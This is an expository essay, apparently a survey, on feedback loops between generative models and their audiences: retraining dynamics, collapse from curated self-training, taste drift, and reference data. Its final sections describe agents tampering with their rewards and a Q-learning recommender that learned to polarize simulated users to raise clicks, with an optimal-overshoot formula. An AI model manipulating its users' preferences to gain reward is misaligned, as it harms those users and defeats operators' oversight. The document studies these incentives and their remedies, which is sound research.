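Suppose the base model writes equal numbers of thrillers and comedies, and λ is 0.1. The table shows what the generator would write once the scores settled. The signals are 0.5 for thrillers and 0.4 for comedies in every row.

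| c for thrillers | c for comedies | Penalty d | Thriller score | Comedy score | Thrillers in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 88% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | over 99.99% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.8 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 55% |

In the third row, the scores perfectly preserve the direction of the signal. Even so, the generator now writes only about one comedy in every 22,000 stories, although the audience likes comedies nearly as much as the other stories.

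This violates the condition in Hardt's proof that every kind of work must stay in the data. If a work disappears, its weight in the total loss is zero, so any score for it fits the data equally well. The penalty d doesn't help, since Hardt applies it only to works in the data. In practice, the score would depend on how the model generalizes from similar works.

The KL penalty meets the condition in theory. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalized generator gives every output some probability if the base model does. But if the generator writes one comedy per 22,000 stories on average, a batch of 10,000 stories will more often than not contain no comedies.

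Generators tend to narrow their output even before retraining on audience response begins. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) finds that post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, reduces variation in the themes, emotions and style of the model's fiction. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured variety in stories that models wrote from prompts. In models trained to reason before answering, variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An operator who counted distinct phrases would have thought the stories were becoming more diverse. A model trained by reinforcement learning with no reward for creative writing kept nearly all its variety.

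Neither study followed a generator through repeated retraining on an audience, but both suggest that some kinds of story may already be scarce when such a loop begins. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to maximizing average reward, and argues that this is why the narrowing persists even under careful tuning. It proposes dividing each output's reward by the output's probability, so that rare outputs count for more.

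Another difficulty is that a story's score can influence readers by determining how much of each genre they get, even though they never see the score and even without a ranking. Suppose the response to a genre is its signal plus half its share of the output, because people come to like what they see more of. With the KL penalty's weight λ at 0.1, a generator that starts at 90% comedies ends at about 98% comedies, while one that starts with an even split ends at over 99% thrillers. This is lock-in, because the outcome depends on the starting mix and the stable signal no longer decides it. With λ at 0.3, both generators end at 78% thrillers. A strong enough KL penalty therefore restores the signal's influence by keeping the output mixed enough for the audience to compare the genres.

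### Tastes that also change for outside reasons

Tastes change with the season, the news and whatever else people are watching. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) treat each round's data as a mixture in which a fraction w comes from a source that the deployed model does not affect, and the rest depends on the model as before. This multiplies the contraction factor ρ by 1 − w, so retraining can converge even when the audience reacts more strongly to the model.

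The audience with a ρ of 1.2 tired of sensationalism so quickly that retraining cycled between 0 and 0.66. If 30% of the responses come instead from people who are new to the generator and still have the original taste of 0.3, ρ falls to 0.84 and retraining settles at 0.3.

If the outside source keeps changing, retraining has no fixed point to reach. Lee and Zrnic bound how much worse retraining does than a sequence of models in which each is stable for its round. The bound grows with the total distance between successive stable models. They tested this on credit data for 30,000 people with simulated reactions. Increasing the fraction of the data that the model did not affect reduced the extra loss when that fraction's distribution stayed fixed, and increased it when the distribution jumped at random every round.

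Slow changes are easier to follow. Suppose that fashion raises m0 by 0.01 each round on the style dial with a = 0.5. The generator eventually stays 0.02 behind m0. Taste stays 0.01 behind m0 because the audience is still seeing work that matches an earlier fashion. The generator follows a change it did not cause, but also delays it.

### Audiences that remember

Retraining returned to m0 on the original style dial partly because taste in that example depended only on m0 and the current setting, so a version's effect on taste vanished when the operator replaced it. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) drops this assumption. Its *transition map* takes the current audience and the deployed model and returns the next audience. The loop comes to rest at a *stable pair*, in which the model is the best fit for the audience and the audience stays the same while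 that model is in use.

Retraining can fail to converge when the next outcome depends directly on the last outcome as well as on the model's prediction. In one example, the next outcome is 1 + 0.6 × the last outcome + 0.6 × the model's prediction. Retraining sets the prediction equal to the last outcome, so any difference between two runs is multiplied by 1.2 each round. Without the term for the last outcome, the difference would be multiplied by 0.6 each round and shrink toward zero.

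To give the style dial a memory, we can let exposure move taste a fraction a of the way from its current level to x, and then let taste return a fraction k of the way to m0:

next m = k m0 + (1 − k)[(1 − a)m + ax].

A generator that matches current taste sets x = m. The bracket then equals m, and the equation becomes

next m = k m0 + (1 − k)m.

The influence a has dropped out because work at exactly the audience's present level does not move it, however impressionable the audience is. If k is above 0, taste returns to m0. With k = 0.05, it moves halfway back in about 14 rounds, so an audience that an earlier version had moved to 0.6 would be near 0.45 by then. With a = 0.5, Brown and colleagues' convergence condition holds exactly when k is above 0.

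If k = 0, taste stays wherever it is. An audience at 0.6 remains there, and retraining correctly finds that the audience likes 0.6. The generator is then following a taste that an earlier version of it created. Wei and colleagues make the same assumption about taste in their model, where preferences move towards the average output and nothing pulls them back.

The value of k may reflect turnover as well as people's tendency to return to old habits. If newcomers with taste m0 replace 5% of the audience each round, the average taste follows the same equation with k = 0.05, even if nobody who stays returns to m0. The average could then look acceptable while the tastes of long-standing readers remained far from where they began.

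### A small bias that accumulates

Now suppose the generator always aims slightly too high, at x = m + e. Each round, the bias moves taste by (1 − k)ae before the next round of retraining, which then treats the new level as the target. The shift stops growing when the return towards m0 cancels it, at a distance from m0 of

(1 − k)ae / k.

With e = 0.02, a = 0.5 and k = 0.05, taste ends at 0.49 instead of 0.3, a shift of 0.19, which is more than nine times the bias. If k were 0.5, the shift would be only 0.01. If k were 0, taste would move by 0.01 every round until the generator reached the top of the dial after 68 rounds.

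Nothing in this loop rewards the shift in taste. The response rises from 0.06 to about 0.10 because b is positive, but if b were −0.2 instead of 0.2, taste would move by exactly the same amount and the response would fall. An operator who removed every incentive to change the audience would still have to look for biases like this one.

The bias would be hard to notice from the generator's fit to its audience, because it lowers response by only 0.0004 each round, both at the beginning and after taste has moved by 0.19. Brown and colleagues saw a related effect in a credit-scoring simulation, where accuracy in most settings became high well before the model stopped changing.

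Such a bias could come from the people who rate the works. *Narrative Flattening* cites an argument that annotators systematically prefer familiar text, and that this preference narrows what models write. The bias could also come from the penalty that keeps a generator close to its base model. If the base model's level is 0.8 and λ is 0.1, the penalty moves taste on the style dial from 0.3 to 0.34 without memory, and to 0.53 with memory and k = 0.05. With memory, the penalty and the audience's tendency to return to m0 are both weak in any one round, so taste settles roughly midway between 0.3 and 0.8. An operator may need the penalty to keep output varied, so choosing a base model whose style is close to the audience's own would be better than dropping the penalty.

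A limited choice of works can have the same effect. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2018) models a news reader whose opinion lies between −1 and 1. Each new opinion is a weighted average of the reader's original opinion, current opinion and latest article, much like taste on the dial with memory, but every article is at −1 or 1. A reader at 0.2 clicks on 60% of positive articles and 40% of negative ones, so a recommender that maximizes clicks mostly shows positive articles. If it showed only positive articles, and the original opinion and the latest article had equal weight, the reader would end at 0.6. In the paper's simulations, personalized recommendations typically made opinions more extreme. Adding randomness weakened this effect but also reduced clicks.

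A generator could avoid the problem by writing an article at 0.2. This gives it an advantage over a ranker with a coarse catalogue, but a generator that has narrowed to two styles loses that advantage.

Waiting longer between versions does not remove the shift. Brown and colleagues analyse a schedule in which the operator retrains only after the audience has settled. On the dial with k = 0.05 and no bias, this schedule halves the distance to m0 in 7 retrainings instead of 14, though each version has to stay in use for several rounds. With a bias of 0.02, taste still ends 0.19 away from m0, because the schedule changes only how fast the loop moves.

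### When a generator simply tracks taste

The models share a fairly demanding set of conditions for retraining to follow tastes that the generator did not create. The operator must retrain on recent responses as they are, without searching for versions of the generator that would do better once the audience has changed. Part of the response must be independent of the generator, and any feedback must be weak enough, or similar enough across genres, that it does not change their ranking. The audience must also keep seeing enough of every kind of work. If a genre's click rate is near 50%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 400 responses. Collecting that many for a genre that makes up 1% of the output takes about 40,000 responses across all genres.

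Under these conditions, a generator can follow an audience whose tastes change for outside reasons, as long as those tastes change slowly compared with the rate of retraining. Whether it also stops following tastes that earlier versions created depends on k. With a = 0.5 and k = 0.05, the lasting shift stays below 0.05 only if the bias in the output stays below about 0.005, or half a percent of the dial. If k is 0, any constant bias, however small, eventually produces a larger shift than that.

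## What happens when a generator trains on its own output, chosen by its audience?

Image generators such as Midjourney offer four pictures for one prompt and let the user choose one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a public dataset, collects pictures that Midjourney users chose this way, so a model trained on it learns from an earlier model's output after an audience has filtered it. The same could happen with stories or songs if people mostly save and share the ones they like.

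An operator can also run this loop deliberately. The current model makes K works for each request, a person picks one, and the operator trains the next model to make the picked works as probable as possible. This requires no reward model or predicted scores, and the works that weren't picked are left out of the training data.

### When taste stays fixed

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens to such a generator if its audience's tastes never change. Each work x has a reward r(x), which measures how much people like it. The probability that someone picks x from a set of K works is proportional to exp(τr(x)), where a higher *sharpness* τ means that people more reliably pick the work they like best.

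The probability that the next model produces a given work x is the current model's probability times an amplification factor. This factor cannot exceed K, because even a work that wins every comparison is at most K times as common among the picks as among the works on offer. When K is large, the factor approaches exp(τr(x)) divided by the average of exp(τr) over the current model's output.

Suppose a generator makes equal numbers of thrillers and comedies, thrillers have a reward 0.2 higher, and the sharpness is 1. People offered one of each would choose the thriller 55% of the time. With large K, the odds of a thriller grow by a factor of exp(0.2), or about 1.22, each round. After 20 rounds they are about 55 to 1, so 98% of the output is thrillers. With K = 2, the odds grow by only 10 or 11% a round, and thrillers reach about 88%.

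A mild preference comes to dominate the output almost completely because each round of picking multiplies the effect of the earlier rounds. Ferbach and colleagues show that with large K and a sharpness of 1, t rounds have exactly the same effect as one round of RLHF on the first model with a KL penalty of weight λ = 1/t, so twenty rounds correspond to λ = 0.05. RLHF normally keeps the base model fixed, but here each model becomes the base for the next, so the restraint weakens every round.

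They also prove a lower bound on progress. Each round raises the average of exp(r) by at least

((K − 1)/K) × variance of exp(r) / highest exp(r).

The loop stops changing only when this variance is zero, so every work still in the output has the same reward. If the first model gives the best-liked works some probability, the output converges to those works in their original proportions. Two styles that tie for most popular can therefore both survive, while a style that people like slightly less disappears. Fixed taste is a stable signal in Hardt's sense, but the final output shows only which works people liked best, not by how much. A work that the first model could not produce will never appear, even if people would have liked it best.

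The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with an image classifier standing in for the audience. When the reward was five times the classifier's probability that a picture showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. In another test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its top class, whichever class that was. This reward wasn't designed to favour any class, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes still became steadily more uneven. An audience that prefers works that are easy to recognize could have a similar effect.

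Adding *reference data*, which come from outside the loop and do not change with the model, limits the collapse. When the training data were one-third picks and two-thirds real photographs, the classes in the confidence test stayed roughly equal in size while the average reward still rose. The amplification limit of K partly explains why the collapse is limited. If picks make up a share η of the training data and η is below 1/K, no work can become more than (1 − η)/(1 − ηK) times as common as it is in the reference data. With four works to choose from (K = 4) and 20% picks (η = 0.2), the limit is 4 times.

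Disagreement within the audience can also preserve variety. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn’t Have to Collapse* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, picks based on several different reward functions lead to a stable mix of competing kinds of work. The conditions matter. Suppose thriller fans make 60% of the picks and comedy fans 40%, and each group gives its own genre a higher reward by the same amount. If the gap is 1, each fan picks their favourite genre 73% of the time in a direct choice, and with large K the output settles at 72% thrillers. If the gap is 0.2, comedies disappear. In this example, the smaller group keeps its genre only if its share of the picks is larger than the chance that a fan picks the other genre in a direct choice, which is 27% in the first case and 45% in the second.

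All of this assumes that the picks reflect what people like. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) studies loops in which the picks are noisy or manipulated. Manipulated picks can pull the model systematically away from what its users want, and the effect of a small manipulation can compound into a large one, just as a small preference can.

### When taste follows the output

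Wei and colleagues keep the picking but let taste move as well. They describe each work by a list of features, such as the probability that it belongs to each genre, and taste by a list of weights on those features. A work's reward is the sum of its features multiplied by the corresponding weights. Two equations then run the loop:

new share of a work = (1 − η) × its share of the reference data + η × its share of the picks

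new taste = (1 − v) × old taste + v × average features of the new output

The *drift rate* v, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the distance to the output that taste moves in one round. At v = 0, the model reduces to the one Ferbach and colleagues studied.

If the operator trains only on picks (η = 1), any single work can be an equilibrium in which the generator makes only that work, the audience's taste matches its features, and neither changes. The loop can therefore lock in on one work, and the starting point determines which one.

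In another example with thrillers and comedies, the audience at first likes both equally. By chance, the first model makes 55% thrillers. The sharpness is 1, K is large, and taste moves 10% of the way towards the output each round. The table shows the results, where taste is the weight on thrillers minus the weight on comedies.

| Round | Thrillers in output | Taste for thrillers over comedies |
|---|---|---|
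| 0 | 55% | 0 |
| 5 | 57% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 67% | 0.13 |
| 15 | 84% | 0.30 |
| 20 | 97% | 0.54 |

If the first model had made 55% comedies, the loop would have ended with comedies instead. If the audience's taste had been fixed, the output would have stayed at 55%, because an audience that likes both genres equally picks them in the proportions on offer. So taste drift causes the entire takeover in this example. After five rounds, the output has moved by only about two percentage points, which an operator could easily mistake for noise.

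As with the small bias on the style dial, nothing in this training rewards changing the audience's taste. The picks also can't show whether the change was worthwhile, because a choice among K works depends only on how the works compare. An audience that became more responsive to everything would make the same picks. The shift towards thrillers is a side effect of copying what people chose. If the objective instead added up reward over several rounds, a change of taste could increase the total.

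Wei and colleagues' lock-in theorem proves that a work takes over if it already dominates the output and taste is already close to its features. For two genres with no features in common, a sharpness of 1 and large K, the theorem requires the leading genre to start with more than 87.5% of the output. With K = 2, it requires about 95%. It does not prove that a work with a slight lead always wins, although a slight lead is enough in the two-genre example. The theorem also requires the winner's features to differ from those of every other work. If two stories have identical features, picking cannot favor one over the other, so the output locks in to a kind of story, not necessarily a single text.

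A tendency to return to earlier tastes offers less protection here than it did on the style dial. On the dial with memory, any pull back towards m0 eventually brought an unbiased generator back too. If taste in the thriller example also returns 5% of the way to neutral each round, thrillers still reach 94% after 20 rounds instead of 97%, and their share keeps growing. This is because retraining on the dial moves the generator straight to what the audience currently prefers, whereas a generator trained on picks starts from its own previous output. A genre that has fallen to 1% has to recover from 1%, and even a weak audience preference for thrillers keeps reducing its share.

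### What reference data change

With enough reference data in every round, Wei and colleagues prove, the loop has only one equilibrium and reaches it from any starting point. Their condition is that the selected share η is less than

1 / (L_p + 2L_w), where L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ).

L_p limits how much a change in the output can change the picks, and L_w does the same for a change in taste. If both effects are weak enough when multiplied by η, the loop converges for the same reason as in Perdomo and colleagues' theorem.

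The constants in the guarantee make its condition very hard to meet. At a sharpness of 1, the condition holds only if picks make up less than 0.28% of the training data. At a sharpness of 5, the limit is about one part in ten billion, so even one pick would violate the condition in a training set of any realistic size.

These limits are worst cases over every possible set of works and features, and particular loops can remain stable with a far larger share of picks. In the two-genre example with an even reference set, a direct calculation gives a limit of 1/(1 + τ/2). At a sharpness of 1, the output returns to an even split as long as picks make up less than two-thirds of the data, which is more than 200 times the guaranteed share. At a sharpness of 5, the limit is 29%. Above the limit, the loop again locks in whichever genre starts ahead, but less completely. With 80% picks and a sharpness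 of 1, that genre ends at 81% of the output. The theorem therefore establishes that enough reference data will stabilize the loop, but an operator can't use it to decide how much to include.

A unique equilibrium also means that the audience's original taste has no influence on where the loop ends, because the loop reaches the same equilibrium whatever that taste was. If the reference data contain 60% thrillers and picks make up half the training data, then at a sharpness of 1, output and taste both settle at 67% thrillers, even for an audience that began by preferring comedies. Adding reference data removes the dependence on accidents of history, but it gives control of the outcome to whoever chooses those data. The audience would regain some influence if its taste were pulled back towards where it started, but these equations include no such pull.

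Wei and colleagues use this to design the reference set. A platform sets minimum shares for the kinds of work it wants to protect, then finds the cheapest reference set that meets them even if the picks contain none of those kinds. In their image test, a set designed this way kept four protected classes above 8% of the output, at about two-thirds of the cost of an even set that also met that threshold.

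### What the image experiments show about taste

Wei and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10 with simulated users. In each of 20 rounds, an image generator made 10,000 pictures, and the simulated audience selected 5,000 of them with a sharpness of 5 and K set to infinity. The features were a classifier's class probabilities. They then fine-tuned the generator on the selected pictures, mixed with real ones in some runs, and updated the audience's taste with a drift rate of 0.01.

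When the training sets contained no real pictures and the audience began with all its weight on airplanes, airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to more than 95%. Cats came to dominate the output when the audience began with its weight on cats. When each training set was 90% real pictures, spread evenly over the ten classes, the output stayed close to uniform from both starting points.

Much of the collapse probably has little to do with changing taste. The audience preferred airplanes from the start, and Ferbach and colleagues had already found on the same dataset that a fixed preference like this is enough to fill the output with them. Taste also moved only 1% of the way towards the output each round. An appendix that varies the drift rate also suggests this, since the slowest drift, 0.01, gave the strongest concentration on airplanes. At 0.3, taste first moved towards the output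 while the output was still mixed, which weakened the preference for airplanes and slowed their takeover. The drift started to reinforce airplanes only after they had become common. Wei and colleagues attribute the differences between their runs with more and less real data to the mixing ratio, since taste evolved similarly in all of them.

Drift slowed the collapse in the one setting where the researchers compared different rates of drift, but it caused the collapse in the thriller example. The effect depends on the audience's initial taste. If the audience starts with a strong preference, drift towards a mixed output weakens it, but if the audience starts neutral, drift creates a preference. A better test of the theory would start with an image generator whose output is slightly uneven and an audience that has no favourite class.

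The runs with 90% real pictures have a similar weakness. If a tenth of those pictures show airplanes, airplanes make up at most 19% of the training set even when every pick is an airplane, so the output should be close to uniform whatever happens to taste. At a drift rate of 0.01, each audience also keeps at least 82% of its original weight on airplanes or cats after 20 rounds. The two runs therefore ended with similar output, but their audiences still wanted quite different things. These runs support the claim that reference data stabilize a generator's output, but they don't show two audiences converging on one taste. At a sharpness of 5, the theorem doesn't support that convergence either.

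The worked examples also differ from the experiments in timing, so a round in them shouldn't be read as one release of a real model. If each model matched its training data exactly, the update equation would take airplanes from 10% to about 94% in a single round at a sharpness of 5, and past 90% in about five rounds at a sharpness of 1. In the experiments, the change at a sharpness of 5 took many rounds, and at a sharpness of 1 the output stayed close to balanced for all 20 rounds. Presumably 1,000 steps of fine-tuning moved the generator only part of the way towards the picks.

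The basic pattern held for other kinds of generator. A diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise step by step, was producing 58 to 59% airplanes after ten rounds in three separate runs. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, was producing more than 90% sports stories within ten rounds when the simulated readers preferred sports. But it also produced an uneven mix when trained only on evenly mixed real news, so its own tendencies, as well as the readers' choices, affected the result.

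### When two generators share their output

Pictures from one generator can end up in another's training data, for instance when both train on images from the web. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) study two generators that each train on real data, their own output and the other's output, with people picking some of the generated works. They prove that the pair settles at a unique stable point if real data make up a large enough share of both training sets. But training on more of the works people pick no longer guarantees that a generator suits its own audience better.

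In their CIFAR-10 experiment, one generator's simulated users liked warm colours and the other's liked cool ones. Each generator trained on 8,000 images a round, half real and half picks. The researchers then gave the warm generator 2,000 more picks per round and compared its average reward after the loop had settled. The extra picks raised the reward when no more than 30% of the warm generator's synthetic data came from the cool generator. They lowered it in a setting where that share was larger, because many of the added images reflected the other audience's taste. Users' tastes are fixed in this model, so the lower reward means only that the generator serves its own users less well.

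Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical example in which a caption model and an image model learn from each other, and this coupling reverses the effect of picks that push in the right direction. The picks raise a feature that people want in captions by 1 unit and lower another feature by 1, but at the stable point, after the models have adjusted to each other, the wanted feature is 0.5 lower than before. Retraining would never reach this stable point, though, because with these numbers one component of any error grows by a factor of about 1.6 each time it passes through both models. The colour experiment is better evidence, because that loop did settle.

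A third test used two copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. One summarized long articles, the other paraphrased short texts, and each trained entirely on data from the other. Their scores on their own tasks hardly changed, but their scores on the other task's inputs improved. An operator who tested each model only on its usual task would have missed most of the effect.

### Language models with a changing mix of users

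Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) simulate a different kind of audience feedback in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*. Groups of users that the system serves badly supply less of the next round's data, as the niche listeners did on the music platform, but here the language model trains on its own answers to the requests that remain. The simulated users do not choose among works, and their tastes do not change.

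In the news task, a language model continued the openings of political articles. The first training set held 3,000 left-leaning articles and 2,000 right-leaning ones, and the researchers then reduced the left-leaning share step by step. They used a classifier to measure how many of the model's continuations of 1,000 balanced test articles were right-leaning. For Llama 3.1 8B, the right-leaning share of continuations rose from 56% to 71% over three rounds in which each new version continued training from the last. When the researchers used the same changing mix of articles but with human-written text, the share rose only to 60%. About three-quarters of the increase therefore came from training on the model's own output, and the rest from the change in the mix. The average quality score of the generated text also fell from 2.54 to 2.25, on a scale that ends at 3, but stayed roughly level when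 the model trained on human text.

Starting each round from the original base model reduced the difference, with the right-leaning share reaching 65% with the model's own text and 61% with human text. Restarting stops shifts from earlier rounds building up in the model's weights, although the training data can still pass those shifts on to the model.

In a second task, Wang and colleagues mixed factual question answering with creative writing and gradually reduced the share of creative requests. The model's preference for non-creative qualities in an answer grew faster than in a loop that reused the same requests each round. In a third task, on mathematics, the gap between easy and hard problems narrowed, but overall accuracy fell, so the smaller gap was no improvement.

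The researchers also tried generating four answers to each request and keeping those that were fluent and close to the original text, while drawing more data from the shrinking group. This was the most effective of the remedies they compared on news. Retaining all earlier training data, including the original human text, slowed the political shift but did not reverse it. On the creative task, retaining earlier data worked better than the four-answer method and kept the model's preferences close to those of a model trained on human text throughout.

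## When does a generator gain by changing its audience?

In the retraining loops described so far, audience taste changed only as a by-product of training. But when a generator is trained to collect reward over many rounds, changing taste in one round can raise its reward in the next. Kasirzadeh and Evans gave the first formal account of this incentive in a 2021 preprint and published the final version in 2023. They wrote about recommenders for news and social media, but most of their argument depends only on how actions, taste and reward affect one another.

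### Drawing the incentive as a diagram

A *causal influence diagram* is a map of a decision problem. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines the version described here. Squares stand for an agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. An arrow means that one thing can directly affect another, except that an arrow into a square shows what information the agent has when it decides. Arrows never form a loop, so a repeating process needs a new set of shapes for each time step.

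A recommender that chooses posts to maximize clicks can affect clicks directly, because people click on what they like, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues call an agent's incentive to influence a variable along such an indirect path, here the user's opinions, an *instrumental control incentive*. The test for this incentive uses a hypothetical case in which the user sees the posts the recommender actually chose but has the opinions that some other posts would have produced. The incentive exists if, under every optimal policy, the expected number of clicks in this case differs from the normal number.

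A causal diagram provably allows an incentive to influence a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from a decision through that variable to a reward. An arrow only means that one thing may affect another, so a diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot establish that it exists or how strong it is.

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram of a recommender, the agent looks at a log of how its recent recommendations performed and picks an article. The user's reaction goes into the log, and the change in the log determines the reward. But the log alone can't explain what happens next, since Alice and Bob had identical logs and different reasons for clicking. The diagram therefore needs a circle for hidden taste, with one arrow from taste to the next log and another from the article to later taste. This creates two kinds of path:

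- article → log → reward
- article → later taste → later log → later reward

The designer wants the short path, but the long path gives the agent a possible reason to change the user. Removing the arrow from taste to the log would break the long path, but the log would then contain no information about how well recommendations had worked, so reinforcement learning would have nothing to plan with.

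Recommender research still uses this structure. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) treats a user's history as the state, a recommended item as the action and the user's engagement as the result. For a generator, the action is a complete work or the next chapter of an unfinished one. It can also be an instruction to the model. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2026) lists system messages, prompts and worked examples among the more expressive ways an operator can intervene in a system with a generative model.

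### Tampering that a policy could learn and tampering that it exploits

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* if the agent has an instrumental goal to affect taste, meaning its actions can change taste and some change would raise its expected reward. They say a policy *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, it acts differently from the policy that the same training would have produced in a world where actions could not affect taste.

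An agent may fail to learn a strategy that would benefit it, so learnable tampering need not occur. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) similarly distinguishes an instrumental control incentive, which concerns what optimal policies could gain from controlling a variable, from an intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy.

The definition of exploitation is too broad on its own. In the loop that trained on picked works, thrillers took over only because taste could drift, so the definition counts this as exploitation. But in that training, a work's effect on later taste could not affect any reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans treat learnability as a necessary condition for tampering, and the thriller loop doesn't meet it.

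### Why remedies for reward tampering mostly fail here

AI safety researchers had already studied agents that interfere with their own reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a small grid world where an agent is supposed to collect diamonds but can step on a tile that makes rocks earn reward too. An agent that maximizes the reward it observes steps on the tile and collects both. This is *reward function tampering*, because the agent has changed the rule that turns events into reward.

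A recommender that polarizes its users doesn't change that rule, since one click still earns one point. It changes how people react, and people are part of its environment, so Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "transition tampering", meaning that it alters how one state of the environment leads to the next. The 2019 paper, however, treats a similar hypothesized case, in which social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes, as tampering with the reward process.

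I expect the distinction between changing the environment and changing the reward to be less sharp for generators than for recommenders, because it depends on how the audience's response enters training. If clicks are the reward, changing people's taste alters only the environment. But if the operator refits a reward model to people's judgements, changing their taste also changes the reward model.

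Most remedies for reward tampering assume that the reward's hidden parameters do not directly affect what happens in the environment. One remedy has the agent infer the intended reward from data that users provide. Another uses the reward function that users would have given if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. A third has the agent judge its plans by its current reward function while anticipating later changes to it. The assumption fails when the audience's taste takes the place of the hidden parameters, because taste directly affects whether people click.

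In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues propose a remedy that does not need the assumption. The operator trains a separate model of the user's preferences and rewards the recommender for the clicks this model predicts. The user's actual opinions then don't affect reward, so the recommender gains nothing by changing them. With the style dial, an operator could score every story against a fixed taste of 0.3. The best setting would be 0.3, however far ahead training counted reward.

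Kasirzadeh and Evans object that people also change for reasons of their own. Someone who becomes interested in politics would keep getting recommendations suited to their old interests. If fashion moved taste to 0.5 on the dial, the generator would stay at 0.3 and get a response of 0.06, whereas a story at 0.5 would get 0.10. Updating the preference model would fix this only if the operator could distinguish changes the generator caused from other changes.

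Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, take a more general approach. They train the agent only on the effects of its action on reward that don't pass through taste, by scoring each action as if taste had changed as it would have after some default action. This removes the incentive to control taste, but the agent can still change taste as a side effect. The method also needs a causal model of the audience, since experiments alone cannot identify these effects beyond a single time step. It is a reasonable safeguard where accidental influence does little harm. But on a dial whose audience never returns to its earlier taste, a small accidental bias moved taste all the way to the top.

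### A recommender that learned to polarize

Kasirzadeh and Evans then tested whether a standard algorithm would find such a strategy. Their simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and earns 1 point per click. It sees only how many articles it has shown from each source and how many the user clicked. The five users start with these chances of clicking:

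| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

The researchers wrote the polarization effect into the simulation. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, capping the chance at 75%. The reverse applies to right-wing users, and centrist users don't change. The researchers based the rule on findings that exposure to opposing views can increase polarization, and they describe the rule as greatly simplified.

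The recommender used *Q-learning*, which estimates by trial and error the total reward each action leads to in each situation. With left-wing users, it showed centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which let it identify the type of user. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked on. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It followed the same pattern for right-wing users, with left and right swapped. Centrists got articles that suited their initial preferences, as we would expect if the policy showed opposing articles only for their effect on taste. The same three phases appeared with users the recommender had not encountered in training.

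The opposing articles come early because they raise the chance of a click only on later articles. Suppose the factor is always 1.1. For a strong-left user, replacing a left-wing article with a right-wing one lowers the immediate chance of a click by 30 percentage points, but raises the chance for each later left-wing article from 40% to 44%. The replacement therefore increases the expected total number of clicks if at least eight left-wing articles follow.

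Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the Q-learning policy with one that recommends at random and with a crude baseline that recommends at random for the first third of the session, then sticks to the source with the most clicks per article. The crude baseline earned a total reward similar to the Q-learning policy's. It also polarizes users a little by accident, since about three of its ten random articles come from the opposing side. Even without a clear advantage in reward over this baseline, the Q-learning policy repeatedly learned to polarize users across training runs. An operator who looked only at clicks would have had little reason to prefer either policy, and little chance of noticing that the Q-learning policy worked by changing users.

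The researchers built the effect into the simulation, so the result is not evidence that real readers polarize in this way. It shows that a simple learner can learn to benefit from changing readers' tastes without any model of taste, using only counts of articles and clicks.

### How far beyond taste a generator should go

The style dial shows how large the incentive is. In the version with memory, if nothing pulls taste back towards its original level, exposure moves taste a fraction a of the way to the generator's setting. A generator that sets x = m + e, overshooting current taste m by e, therefore raises taste by ae.

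The overshoot costs e² in response straight away. In return, every later round begins with taste higher by ae. If the generator overshoots by the same amounts as it otherwise would have in those rounds, each later response is higher by abe. The discount factor g makes reward one round ahead count g times as much as reward now, reward two rounds ahead g² times as much, and so on. The later gains are worth

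abe(g + g² + g³ + …) = abe × g / (1 − g).

Subtracting the cost e² and setting the derivative with respect to e to zero gives the best overshoot:

e = abg / (2(1 − g)).

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the overshoot is 0 at g = 0, 0.05 at g = 0.5 and 0.45 at g = 0.9. Unlike an accidental bias, this overshoot is favored by the training objective, and it grows as the objective gives more weight to later responses.

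The formula is a product, so the incentive disappears if exposure doesn't change taste (a = 0), all tastes yield the same reward (b = 0), or the objective excludes later reward (g = 0). If b is negative, the generator gains by making its audience's taste less sensational, and the best setting is below current taste. When g = 0, the generator has no such incentive within its own training, but an operator can bring it back by choosing between finished versions based on their long-run results.

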